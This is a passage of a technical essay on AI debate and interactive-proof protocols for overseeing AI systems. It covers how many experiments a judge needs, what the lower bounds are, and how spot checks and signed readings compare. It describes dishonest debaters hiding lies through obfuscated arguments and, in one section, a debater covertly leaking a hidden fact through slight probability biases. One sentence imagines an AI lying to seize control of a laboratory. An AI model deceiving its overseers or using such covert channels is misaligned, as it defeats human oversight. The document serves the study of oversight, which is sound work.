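$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round, $n$ is the length of the question, and the circuit may consult Alice at every gate. With two subclaims, $2^{3q}$ is 64. With ten it is about a billion, and with 99 studies it is about $10^{89}$. Bob may be able to manage with less, since this is only an upper bound, but as it stands the theorem promises nothing practical for a literature review that compares all its studies in one round.

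The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find Bob. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely and corrects him wherever Alice could distinguish his probabilities from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for outside researchers, says the procedure takes exponential time and suggests that this is probably unavoidable. AISI also notes that the protocol leaves out the counterarguments that were in the 2018 version. In the factoring example, Bob has a short proof that $N$ is composite but no turn in which to present it.

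Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, was impressed by the formalisation but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Later work supports her for arguments that depend on every step.

### How much checking a sensitive argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with random checks, so he never needs to know which of Alice's answers is false. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob first works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and she loses immediately if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, more often choosing the ones that matter more, and the debate continues on it.

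Suppose a question is decided by the majority of 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 support her conclusion. If the majority don't support it, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding an error. If she claims only 50 of the 99, a single error could change the result, and his chance of finding it may be as low as one in fifty.

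The sensitivity limit is the same $\rho$ as in prover-estimator debate. With $d$ levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ in each run. For three levels and $\rho=4$, this lower bound is 1/64, so about 290 runs are enough to catch a lie with 99% probability. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 small claims.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it applies to each question separately, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does. Li and colleagues say the second improvement should make training easier.

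They also proved that the method is close to optimal. If each of an argument's $d$ levels has sensitivity at least $\rho$, and the small claims at the bottom are all different, any checker who can only ask the judge for answers needs on the order of $\rho^d$ answers. Alice's original argument had two levels of a million steps, and every step had to be right, so $\rho$ is a million and $\rho^2$ is $10^{12}$. For such arguments, no other set of rules that relies only on the judge's answers will recover the saving. A better protocol would need some other access to the judge, such as knowledge of how she reaches her decisions, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could read human judgement like a program.

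A good protocol may still be hard to learn. The guarantees assume that Alice and Bob can find their best strategies, whereas Lechner and colleagues study debaters who start without knowing what will convince the judge. They construct problems that two opposed debaters never learn to solve but two cooperating debaters learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. They also study unreliable feedback. For any fixed number $d$ above one, some problems lead to $d$ mistakes when feedback is perfect, but to a number proportional to $dk$ when $k$ rulings are wrong.

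### When the steps are experiments

In all of this work, the last step is a question to a human judge. Li and colleagues' proof relies only on each final question having a fixed answer, so a furnace could replace the judge if it gave the same reading every time. Their count of questions would then be a count of experiments. In the example with three levels of 99 subclaims, running 290 tests at one a day would take less than ten months, while running all 970,299 would take more than 2,600 years.

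The recent protocols help with long derivations made of experiments if many experiments support the same conclusion and no single one is decisive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect much scientific and legal evidence to be like this. They suggest that debaters could use Lean for mathematical subclaims, since one wrong step invalidates a proof, and prover-estimator debate for claims based on noisy evidence.

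But some empirical claims are as fragile as proofs. Suppose Alice says that none of the 10,000 alloys in a certain family melts above 1,500 °C. One exception refutes her claim, so $\rho$ is 10,000. If there is exactly one exception, melting 100 alloys chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Alice doesn't need cryptography to hide the exception, because nobody knows which alloy it is until someone melts it. The lower bound applies here too, unless a theory of alloys lets the judge predict some of the results without melting the alloys.

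AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one fragile step. For example, someone has to decide exactly what the question means before counting studies, and a mistake there invalidates everything that follows. AISI also warns that pieces of evidence that look independent may share a source. The corrected definition of stability allows the errors in different studies to be related in any way, but the final check still has to detect an error. If thirty laboratories used thermometers from the same faulty batch, a judge who repeats one of their measurements with another thermometer from that batch will confirm the wrong temperature.

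Bob could try a laboratory version of the trapdoor question. He melts an alloy in private, records the melting temperature, and asks a fresh copy of Alice to predict it from the alloy's recipe. If her prediction is badly wrong, the judge has a reason to doubt her other predictions, though she can avoid the test by saying that she doesn't know.

An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she makes. This is reasonable if she has read the laboratory records or can predict the results reliably. But the network that predicted 1,412 °C for a new alloy may not produce any subclaims. If so, these protocols cannot break its prediction down, and the judge's best option is to melt a sample.

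## What debate certifies when its parties can consult the world

In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a step can be a physical experiment, such as melting a sample, because the oracle can be a sensor or a search engine as well as a human judge. Two debaters can argue over a long series of experiments, and the judge may need to carry out only one of them. But the protocol works only if the honest debater already knows how the experiments will turn out.

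### Narrowing a long run to one step

Everyone in the debate has the same program $M$, which may query the oracle. The program takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ bits of memory. Alice claims that it ends with "yes", and Bob claims that it ends with "no".

1. Alice writes down the full contents of the program's memory halfway through the run.
2. If the final answer is wrong, there is an error in the first half of the run or in the second. Bob says which half.
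3. Alice writes down the memory halfway through that half, and Bob chooses again.
4. After about $\log_2 T$ rounds, the dispute is about a single step. The judge checks it, and queries the oracle if the step calls for a query.

A run of a million steps takes about twenty rounds. An honest Alice always wins, because the program passes through every state she writes down. If she is lying, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob can find the half that contains it by running the program himself.

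Theorem 5.1 in the paper bounds each honest debater's time by $O(T\log T)$, meaning at most some fixed multiple of $T\log T$. The judge needs time $O(S\log T)$ and makes $O(1)$ queries, a number that does not grow with the length of the run. For a run of a million steps ($T$) with 10,000 bits of memory ($S$), she reads about twenty memory states, or 200,000 bits, and makes at most one query.

Another version spares the judge most of this reading. Alice writes out the whole run, Bob names one step, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier entries it depends on. The judge's time falls to $O(l\log T)$, where $l$ is the length of a query, so it no longer depends on the program's memory.

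The debaters also make queries, but these do not count towards the judge's total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret a debater's query as a prediction of the oracle's answer, based on what the model learned before or during debate training. In the alloy example, the debaters predict what the furnace will do, and only the judge has to use the furnace.

### A thousand experiments

Suppose a laboratory plans to heat 1,000 alloys to 1,500 °C, one a day, to find out whether more than 600 of them melt. This would take nearly three years. Alice predicts every result and keeps a running total, which ends at 612. Bob can predict the results too, and he knows that only 590 would melt.

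If Alice's addition is correct, at least 22 of her entries are false. Bob names alloy 417, which she listed as melting. The judge heats it, it stays solid, and Alice loses after one day of laboratory work. If Alice had instead raised her total from 300 to 302 after a single alloy, Bob would have named that line, and the judge could have settled the dispute without using the furnace.

Bob's knowledge makes a large difference. Without him, a judge could test one of the 612 supposed successes at random, but if exactly 22 were false, she would have only a 3.6% chance of picking a false one.

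The protocol also works when later experiments depend on earlier ones. Suppose the recipe for alloy 418 depends on whether alloy 417 melted. If Alice lies about alloy 417, she can still predict everything else correctly, although some of her predictions will be for alloys the laboratory would never have made. The judge checks each step against the entries before it, so Bob has to name alloy 417 itself.

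Li and colleagues note that this protocol could replace the repeated random checks in their own method with a single query. But the debaters would then have to work through the entire tree of subclaims, and Bob would have to know which were false.

### When the same test gives different results

Two samples made from the same recipe may behave differently in the furnace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a version of debate for noisy oracles, where each query has a fixed probability of getting a "yes". In this version, Alice claims that the program ends with "yes" at least two thirds of the time.

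1. Alice states the probability that the next result is "yes", say 0.7.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.62 and 0.85 give 0.47.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, they record "yes"; otherwise they record "no". Here they record "yes" and move on to the next step.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks the probability is wrong. The judge then repeats the disputed test many times and rules against Alice if the proportion of "yes" results is too far from her figure.
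5. If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the program's final output.

If Alice chose the random numbers herself, she could state accurate probabilities and still pick whichever results suited her. Adding a number from each debater prevents this, because the total is random as long as either number is.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which is supposed to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find such a flaw in a certain study, and Bob objects. The judge sends the study to human raters, and Alice wins if the proportion who find the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

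Noisy results can require a lot of repetition. Suppose Alice says that 60% of samples of an alloy melt and the true figure is either 50% or 60%. The judge can test $n$ samples and set the cut-off at 55%. With about 270 samples, the standard error is 3 percentage points, and she has about a 5% chance of being wrong in either case. The inequality that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their proofs is

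$$\Pr\big[|\hat\mu-p|\ge s\big]<2e^{-s^2n/3},$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat\mu$ is the observed proportion. With $s=0.05$, it would require about 4,400 samples for the same assurance. It is simple and always valid, but much looser than the usual approximation.

### Small errors that add up

Alice can state a slightly wrong probability at every step without any single error being large enough for the judge to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the damage by requiring the program to be $K$-Lipschitz. This means that for every question $x$ and every other oracle $\mathcal O'$,

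$$\big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal O'}(x)=1]\big|<K\max_z\big|\Pr[\mathcal O(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal O'(z)=1]\big|.$$

If no test's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K$ percentage points.

A program that picks one of the 1,000 alloys at random, heats it and reports the result has a $K$ of about 1. A program that answers "yes" only if all 1,000 alloys melt can have a $K$ of about 1,000. If every alloy is certain to melt, the answer is always "yes", but if each has a 0.1% chance of staying solid, the answer is "no" about 63% of the time.

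The costs of the three versions are as follows.

| Version | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the run | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Naming one step | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ | $O(1)$ |
| Noisy oracle | $O(K^2T\log T)$ | $O(K^2+l\log T)$ | $O(K^2)$ |

In the noisy version, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and she can widen this gap by repeating the debate.

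The constants hidden in the last row are huge. If Bob objects, the judge repeats the test $192d^2\ln 100$ times, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. That is about 20 million repeats for $K=1$ and about 20 trillion for $K=1{,}000$. Running the whole programme once would take only 1,000 experiments, and by definition it gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. Even when $K=1$, the protocol with these constants saves experiments only for programmes of more than about 20 million tests. Better constants may well be possible, but the theorem guarantees a saving only if $K^2$ grows more slowly than $T$.

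*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a companion project in Lean, contains a computer-checked proof that the noisy protocol reaches the right verdict with the required probability. The formalization counts only oracle queries as time, leaves out memory, and uses an outside source of random numbers. Its constants differ from the paper's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt.

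### Winning honestly while hinting at something else

The judge must allow small errors because her estimate comes from a limited number of tests. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can use this tolerance to communicate something other than the answer.

In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though nobody has asked her about the cause. She can argue correctly that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that points towards poor maintenance.

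In their formal version, Alice wants to reveal a hidden fact with two possible values. She adds a small amount $\Delta$ to every probability she states if the fact has one value, and subtracts it if the fact has the other. Holland and colleagues prove that when $\Delta<1/(16d)$, her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's true probability of answering "yes". Over $T$ rounds, the information revealed about the hidden fact is at least of order

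$$h\min\{1,\Delta^2T\},$$

where $h$ is the judge's initial uncertainty about the fact, in bits.

For $K=1$, the largest bias this result covers is about 0.04 percentage points. At that bias, $\Delta^2T$ is still below 0.0002 after 1,000 rounds, so the theorem guarantees only a tiny leak from the alloy programme. $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. The result also assumes that every test's true probability is between 0.01 and 0.99, which excludes tests that always come out the same way.

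Choosing between correct answers can reveal much more in a single step. Holland and colleagues describe a search through a list where one half holds three quarters of the correct entries, and the hidden fact is which half. A program that picks entries at random until it finds a correct one will return an entry from that half three times out of four. The answer is always correct, but its position is evidence about the hidden fact. A debater who can influence where the program looks can make this evidence stronger.

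Holland and colleagues' partial remedy lets Bob challenge a run of stated probabilities that are all slightly wrong in the same direction. The judge averages the errors over the last $W$ rounds, so she can detect a constant bias of about $1/(d\sqrt W)$. A debater with a bias at least this large wins with probability at most 1/150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. To catch the largest bias that was safe for a debater before, the judge needs a window of about 256 rounds, so she has to estimate the true probabilities for up to 256 different tests instead of the one that the original protocol needed. They claim only that the remedy limits one way of leaking information.

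### What the judge can conclude

When Alice wins an ordinary debate, the judge has good reason to believe that the program would have ended with "yes". The judge would have reached the same answer with unlimited queries and enough time to follow every instruction. In the caffeine example, this answer is the conclusion of a review carried out according to the researcher's plan. Whether the review is right that caffeine helps students also depends on the quality of the plan and the studies.

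Brown-Cohen and colleagues let Alice propose the plan, so the researcher doesn't have to write it. Alice justifies the plan step by step, and the program checks her justification before carrying out the plan. However, a person must be able to judge each step.

The guarantee also requires an honest debater who can predict the oracle's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes very accurate predictions of human judgement on every query, which may overestimate what AI systems can do. They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. The assumption is even stronger for laboratory work, because a language model is trained on a great many human opinions but may have no training data about, for example, an alloy that nobody has made before.

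Suppose Alice and Bob are each right about 99% of alloys, with independent errors. An honest list of 1,000 predictions will contain about ten mistakes, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 23,000. Even if Alice's total is so far above 600 that ten mistakes could not matter, she loses under the deterministic rules if Bob names one of the mistakes. If he doesn't know where they are and picks an entry at random, he has a 1% chance of winning. The verdict then depends mainly on what Bob happens to know, and a dishonest Alice can exploit this, as with obfuscated arguments.

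In the extreme case, neither debater knows anything about the alloy that decides the question. Each can assert an answer, but the judge learns the truth by heating the alloy. The debate contributes nothing, except perhaps by telling her which alloy matters.

The noisy protocol lets Alice state a probability, but that doesn't help here, because the probability must be how often the test would give "yes" if repeated, not how confident she is about the result. Suppose an alloy always melts below 1,500 °C but Alice has no idea whether it does. If she honestly says 0.5, the judge repeats the test, gets "yes" every time, and rules against her.

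The debaters could instead do the experiments themselves. Alice heats all 1,000 alloys, Bob heats them again to check her, and the judge heats one. This still helps a judge who has little time or no staff, but it raises the total from 1,000 experiments to 2,001. The noisy protocol requires far more. For $K=1$ and 1,000 steps, an honest debater may take about 50 million samples at each step. A computer might manage this by sampling its own predictions, but nobody could do it with a furnace. So the reduction view may be right here that a missing fact is just a matter of the work needed to find it, but debate has moved most of that work to the debaters.

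Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect real human judgements to be used only during training. After deployment, Alice and Bob still debate, but users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. If the question is about a new alloy, users are relying on the two debaters' predictions without having tested the alloy. A laboratory could instead run a test whenever Bob objects, but this would not catch mistakes that both debaters make.

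The theorems also do not show that training will produce debaters who follow the honest strategy. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists exploration guarantees and good human input among the other requirements. An exploration guarantee would be a reason to believe that training has covered enough strategies to reveal that honesty wins.

### Two worlds that differ in one fact

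Better debaters can't always remove the judge's need to run an experiment. The following bound follows in a few lines from the definitions of completeness and soundness, though it does not appear in the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate.

Let $u$ be a query that decides the question, such as whether a certain alloy melts below 1,500 °C. In world 1, the oracle answers "yes" to $u$, and the correct answer to the whole question is "yes". In world 0, both answers are "no". Every other query has the same answer in both worlds.

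- In world 1, Alice is honest. Bob lies by doing exactly what an honest Bob would do in world 0, which only requires him to pretend that the answer to $u$ is "no".
- In world 0, Bob is honest. Alice lies by doing exactly what an honest Alice would do in world 1.

In both worlds, Alice argues as if the alloy melts and Bob argues as if it doesn't. The judge therefore sees the same exchange, or, if the debaters use random numbers, the same exchanges with the same probabilities. Unless she queries $u$, everything else she can look up is also the same, so her verdict must be too. Therefore

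$$\Pr[\text{accept in world 1}]-\Pr[\text{accept in world 0}]\le\Pr[\text{judge queries }u].$$

Completeness makes the first probability at least $c$, and soundness makes the second at most $s$. It follows that

$$c-s\le\Pr[\text{judge queries }u].$$

For a protocol that is always right, $c=1$ and $s=0$, so the judge must always query $u$ in these debates. With thresholds of 3/5 and 2/5, she must query it at least a fifth of the time. The proof doesn't depend on the debaters' computing power.

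Li and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove their lower bound. They change a set of the oracle's answers at once and show that the judge's verdict can change only if she queries something in the set. The argument therefore covers facts that also affect other measurements. If an alloy's melting point also affects its density, the original and changed worlds differ in both measurements, and the judge can tell them apart with either one.

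The important question for the reduction view is whether a second world is possible. The factors of a 600-digit number follow from the number, so no world has the same number but different factors. The bound therefore doesn't apply, and a debater can prove the factors to a judge who makes no observations. But the judge's notes are consistent with the new alloy melting either above or below 1,500 °C. If she can't work out which from anything else available to her, no debate can settle the question without a test.

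This is consistent with the earlier example, in which the judge ran only one of 1,000 experiments. She has to query $u$ when the debaters disagree about it, but not in every debate. Suppose the question is whether all 1,000 alloys melt, and 999 of them do. Any of the alloys could be the one that doesn't, so the judge needs access to all 1,000 samples, even though she uses the furnace only once, to test the one Bob names.

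The same reasoning applies to noisy tests. If 60% of samples melt in world 1 and 50% in world 0, the debaters' arguments can again be identical, and the judge can tell the worlds apart only by running her own tests. If she fixes the number of tests in advance and wants at most a 5% chance of error in either world, she still needs about 270.

### Reading the transcript and running the experiment

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures "debate query complexity", the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, counting both the debaters' messages and the original input, to reach the correct verdict. This is different from the number of experiments, though the two are easy to confuse.

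The number of bits the judge reads can be very small. Suppose the question is what a circuit outputs, where a circuit is a network of logic gates that each combine two bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's value for that gate and the gate's two inputs. For a circuit with $m$ gates, this takes $\log_2 m+3$ bits.

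More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge can decide a problem with $n$ bits of input by reading $O(\log n)$ bits exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that can depend on the input's size but not its contents.

They conclude that a judge needs only around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This somewhat overstates the result, because their formula depends on the size of the circuit, giving about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion. Both are still tiny compared with the length of the argument.

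If each input bit is the result of a furnace test, at most two of the 20 bits the judge reads are test results, and most of the others give Bob's address. On this measure, reading one digit of the address counts the same as watching a coating for thirty years. The model also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and can see the whole input. The 2026 paper leaves open how queries to human judgement would affect the total.

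Its lower bound for judges who use random numbers uses another version of the two-worlds argument. If the answer depends on every input bit, for each bit there are two inputs that differ only in that bit and have opposite answers. The proof constructs one transcript that could arise honestly from either input. A judge who doesn't read the bit that differs must give the same verdict on both, so she is wrong about one of them. Because she has to be able to reach any of the $n$ bits, she needs at least $\log_2 n-3$ queries to err with probability at most a third.

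### Making a lie unprofitable

A judge who can rarely afford an experiment may still be able to discourage lying. None of the debate papers above makes the following calculation, but it is a simple one. Suppose a lie earns a debater $g$ if the judge doesn't check it. The judge checks with probability $a$, and a debater she catches loses the gain and pays a penalty $P$. The expected profit from lying is

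$$(1-a)g-aP,$$

which is negative only when

$$P>\frac{1-a}{a}\,g.$$

If the judge checks 1% of claims, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. At 10% it must be more than nine times the gain, and at 0.1% more than 999 times.

This is a much weaker guarantee than soundness. The two-worlds bound gives $c-s\le0.01$ for a judge who queries the deciding fact only 1% of the time. If she accepts 60% of true claims, some liar can get her to accept at least 59% of false ones. The penalty deters that liar only if he cares about it, whereas soundness has to hold for every possible debater.

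In training, developers can choose the rewards, so they can set a penalty of 100 for a lie that gains 1. But the judge misses 99 lies on average for every one it catches, and training must run long enough for the rare penalties to have an effect. After training, somebody must still be able to impose the penalty. A lie that gave an AI system control of the laboratory might be worth more to it than any penalty, and might leave nobody able to impose one.

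Penalties also don't correct honest mistakes. If a network's best prediction is 1,412 °C for an alloy that melts at 1,450 °C, it has no more accurate answer to give. It might learn to avoid the penalty by declining to answer, but then the judge still wouldn't know the melting point.

Random checks are most useful when nobody can tell the judge where to look. If Bob knows which of Alice's claims are false, the judge can run experiments only on the claims he disputes. If he disputes fewer than 1% of her claims, a judge who can check 1% of them can check every disputed claim.

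## How few observations are enough, with one prover or with two

With two debaters, a judge can skip nearly all her experiments, but only if at least one debater is honest and knows the results. Debate also needs two AI models with the same abilities and the right incentives to oppose each other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on these conditions and ask whether a judge could manage with a single prover. Complexity theorists showed more than thirty years ago that she can for pure calculation, but their method fails when one of the steps is an experiment such as a furnace test.

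### Turning a problem into polynomials

The class IP contains the problems that a polynomial-time judge can settle by asking one untrusted prover randomly chosen questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, so for calculations one prover is as useful as two debaters.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. It replaces "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$, "not $x$" with $1-x$, and "$x$ or $y$" with $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These expressions give the right answers when the variables are 0 or 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 5 or 417. The judge does the arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime.

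A simplified version shows how she uses this. Suppose Alice claims that a formula $\varphi$ is true for exactly $K$ of the $2^n$ settings of its $n$ variables.

1. Alice sends a polynomial $g(X)$. She says it is the sum of $\varphi$ over all settings of the other variables, with the first variable left as $X$.
2. The judge checks that $g(0)+g(1)=K$. If $K$ is false and the check passes, $g$ must be the wrong polynomial.
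3. The judge picks a random field element $r$ and asks Alice to justify the value $g(r)$. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 points, so in a field of a million elements a wrong $g$ has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being right at $r$.
4. They do the same for each remaining variable. At the end, the judge calculates $\varphi$ herself at $n$ random field elements.

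The proof of the full theorem also has to handle alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers. Keeping the degrees low then takes extra work, but the proof ends with the same calculation.

Now suppose $\varphi$ contains the question "does the alloy with recipe $z$ melt below 1,500 °C?", where $z$ is a string of bits. In the last step the judge needs the answer for a recipe whose first bit is 417, and no such alloy exists. We could invent answers for these impossible recipes, but the method works only if all the answers, real and invented, lie on one low-degree polynomial. If the oracle is a random function, they almost certainly don't. Relative to a random oracle, IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE with probability one.

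Debate avoids this difficulty because Alice and Bob take turns choosing values for the variables, and the judge evaluates $\varphi$ only once, at actual bits. If that requires a furnace test, the test is of a real recipe. DEBATE = PSPACE therefore relativises, meaning that it holds whatever the oracle is. Similarly, two provers who can't communicate with each other can reach the larger class NEXP for ordinary problems but not relative to a random oracle, while Barnes and Christiano's extended version of debate reaches it in both cases.

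UK AISI's alignment team made this a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote: to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize". The team's reason is that people resemble oracles. We can ask a person a question, but we can't write her down as a circuit or ask her about field elements.

The team has no exact definition of a non-relativising result, and would welcome a counterexample to the rule, because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule applies when the judge is something like a person, and other techniques are available when the judge can be a precise program. Relativising is also not enough by itself, because a single oracle shared by everyone can represent the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines. This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving used two oracles.

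A defender of the reduction view could reply that if the laws of physics fix an alloy's melting point, somebody could write the furnace experiment into $\varphi$ as a long calculation. The polynomials would then work, and one prover could convince a judge who had no furnace. But $\varphi$ would have to include a full description of the sample, and nobody has a comparable description for facts like the coin toss in the locked room.

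### A thousand readings

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that with a single prover, no succinct argument can cover every computation that queries the random oracle. "ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which all parties can query the same random function. An argument is a proof system that has to be sound only against cheating provers with limited computing time, and it is succinct if checking takes far less work than the computation. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, point out that the result holds even if the judge and the prover exchange messages.

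Chen and colleagues explain that some computations make many queries and give the wrong result if any single answer is wrong, so a judge with only one prover has to check every answer.

Suppose a laboratory has heated 1,000 alloys to 1,500 °C and recorded which ones melted. Alice knows the results, and the judge can repeat any test. Alice claims that an odd number melted. If the true number is even, she can support her claim with a list of results that contains only one false reading. A judge who repeats 44 tests at random has a 4.4% chance of finding that reading, and the judge would have to repeat 990 to have a 99% chance.

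Now change the question to whether more than 500 melted, and suppose everyone already knows that the true number is either at most 400 or above 600. Alice then needs more than 100 false readings to change the answer. Each random check has at least a 10% chance of hitting one, so 44 checks all miss with probability at most

$$0.9^{44}\approx0.0097,$$

which is less than 1%.

With two debaters, one check is enough for either question, provided that Bob is honest and knows the readings.

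The impossibility theorem is about random functions. Melting points aren't random, since alloys with similar recipes often melt at similar temperatures. The theorem rules out a single protocol that works for every oracle and every computation, but it doesn't rule out protocols that exploit a pattern in a particular oracle or a safety margin in a particular computation. Chen and colleagues found protocols of both kinds.

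### Spot checks with a safety margin

A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. The question about a majority of alloys is 0.1-robust, given what everyone knows about the total, but the question about an odd number isn't robust to even one changed answer.

Their simplest protocol for robust computations has three stages.

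1. Alice runs the whole computation and records every query and answer. She hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and so on until one short string is left, which she sends to the judge. This commits her to the list, since she can't feasibly find a different list that gives the same string.
2. She proves that the computation would end with "yes" if the answers on her list were correct. This stage involves no experiments, so an ordinary succinct argument is enough.
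3. The judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. Alice reveals them, with the hashes that show they belong to the list, and the judge repeats those tests.

For 1,000 readings, revealing an entry takes ten hashes. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ there are 20 checks. If at least a tenth of the entries are false, the checks miss all the false ones with probability at most $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The theorem guarantees only that a cheating prover who runs in polynomial time succeeds at most half the time. It assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist, meaning functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Running more checks, such as the 44 above, lowers the chance that cheating succeeds.

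The judge could also have ignored Alice, tested about 115 alloys at random and gone with the majority, with about a 1% chance of being wrong. So for a simple count with a wide margin, Alice saves her a bit more than half the tests. The saving is much larger when the margin is narrow. Suppose there are a million alloys and the true share is either at most 49% or above 51%. Spot checks of Alice's list need about 460 tests, while a judge sampling alone needs more than 13,000. The number of tests grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ with spot checks and $1/\varepsilon^2$ with sampling alone.

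A prover also helps when each test depends on the results of earlier ones, so that there is no population to sample. Here a false entry can change which alloys the laboratory tests next. Chen and colleagues' definition allows for this by letting the altered run continue from the false entry, with correct answers to later queries, and counting only the entries that somebody altered. A search that picks each new alloy based on the last result may therefore have no safety margin, since one early false entry can lead it to entirely different alloys.

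Chen and colleagues also have versions that are sound against dishonest provers with unlimited computing time. If no query depends on another's answer, the judge needs on the order of $\sigma/\varepsilon$ queries to reduce the error to $2^{-\sigma}$. If the queries come in $d$ levels, each depending on the ones before, she needs roughly $d$ times as many. Her running time includes a term proportional to $\varepsilon\ell D$, where $\ell$ is the number of queries in the full programme and $D$ is the depth of the circuit. For a fixed margin, she therefore runs fewer experiments than the full programme contains, but her other work still grows with the number it contains.

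They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against random honest mistakes, but it doesn't help the spot-checker in the odd-number example. If the laboratory tests three samples of every alloy and takes the majority, Alice has to falsify two readings out of 3,000 instead of one out of 1,000, a smaller fraction. Chen and colleagues list a proper theory of redundancy among their open questions.

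### One query, if the oracle is a polynomial

Their other protocol works for fragile computations too, including the odd-number question, but it needs an oracle whose answers lie on a low-degree polynomial $O$. Alice commits to two polynomials. One, $G$, encodes the computation's queries, so that $G(i)$ is query number $i$. The other, $F$, encodes the answers, so that $F(z)=O(G(z))$ for every field element $z$. She proves that the computation would accept with these queries and answers. The judge then picks a random field element $u$, Alice reveals $G(u)$ and $F(u)$, and the judge makes one query to check that

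$$F(u)=O(G(u)).$$

If Alice has lied about any answer, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at very few points. For a million queries, an oracle of degree 100 and a field with $2^{128}$ elements, the chance that $u$ is one of those points is about $3\times10^{-31}$. The theorem also assumes that the "short integer solution" problem is hard. The problem is to find a combination of given vectors, with small whole-number coefficients, that adds up to zero modulo some number.

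The single query is at a field point, like the earlier recipe whose first bit is 417. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle can answer there, and note that anyone can extend a database to such points by a standard method. But the extension mixes the records together. If reading 0 is $a$ and reading 1 is $b$, the line through them is $a+(b-a)z$, which equals $5b-4a$ at $z=5$. If one polynomial is fitted through 1,000 readings, its value at a new point depends on all of them.

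Before the judge can make its one query, somebody must already have collected every furnace reading and combined them correctly, and the judge has to trust that party's answer. This could work for a copy of the web held by a trusted library. In a laboratory, whoever runs the oracle would have to do the 1,000 experiments instead of the judge. Alice may also need many queries to build $F$, up to the number of queries in the computation multiplied by the oracle's degree, or 100 million in the example above. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

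### Signed results

Chiesa and colleagues suggest a more direct approach if the judge is going to trust a laboratory's readings. The laboratory digitally signs each query together with its answer. Anyone with the laboratory's public key can check the signature, and nobody without its private key can forge one.

Alice then has to prove that she holds 1,000 correctly signed readings and that an odd number of them say "melted". This statement involves only strings and signatures, with no black box, so ordinary succinct arguments apply again. The judge runs no experiments, however fragile the computation is. Chiesa and colleagues prove this for every oracle-aided computation, assuming collision-resistant hash functions. The laboratory must sign only genuine answers and keep its key secret. A valid signature proves where a reading came from, but not that the thermometer was accurate.

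For the 1,000 readings, the options compare as follows. The figures give the number of tests the judge must run for about 99% confidence.

| Arrangement | Was the number odd? | Did most melt, with a 10% margin? | What she relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000 | about 115 | Her own furnace |
| One prover and random checks | 990 | 44 | Alice can't break the hash function |
| Two debaters | 1 | 1 | One is honest and knows the readings |
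| One prover and signed readings | 0 | 0 | The laboratory signs only genuine results |

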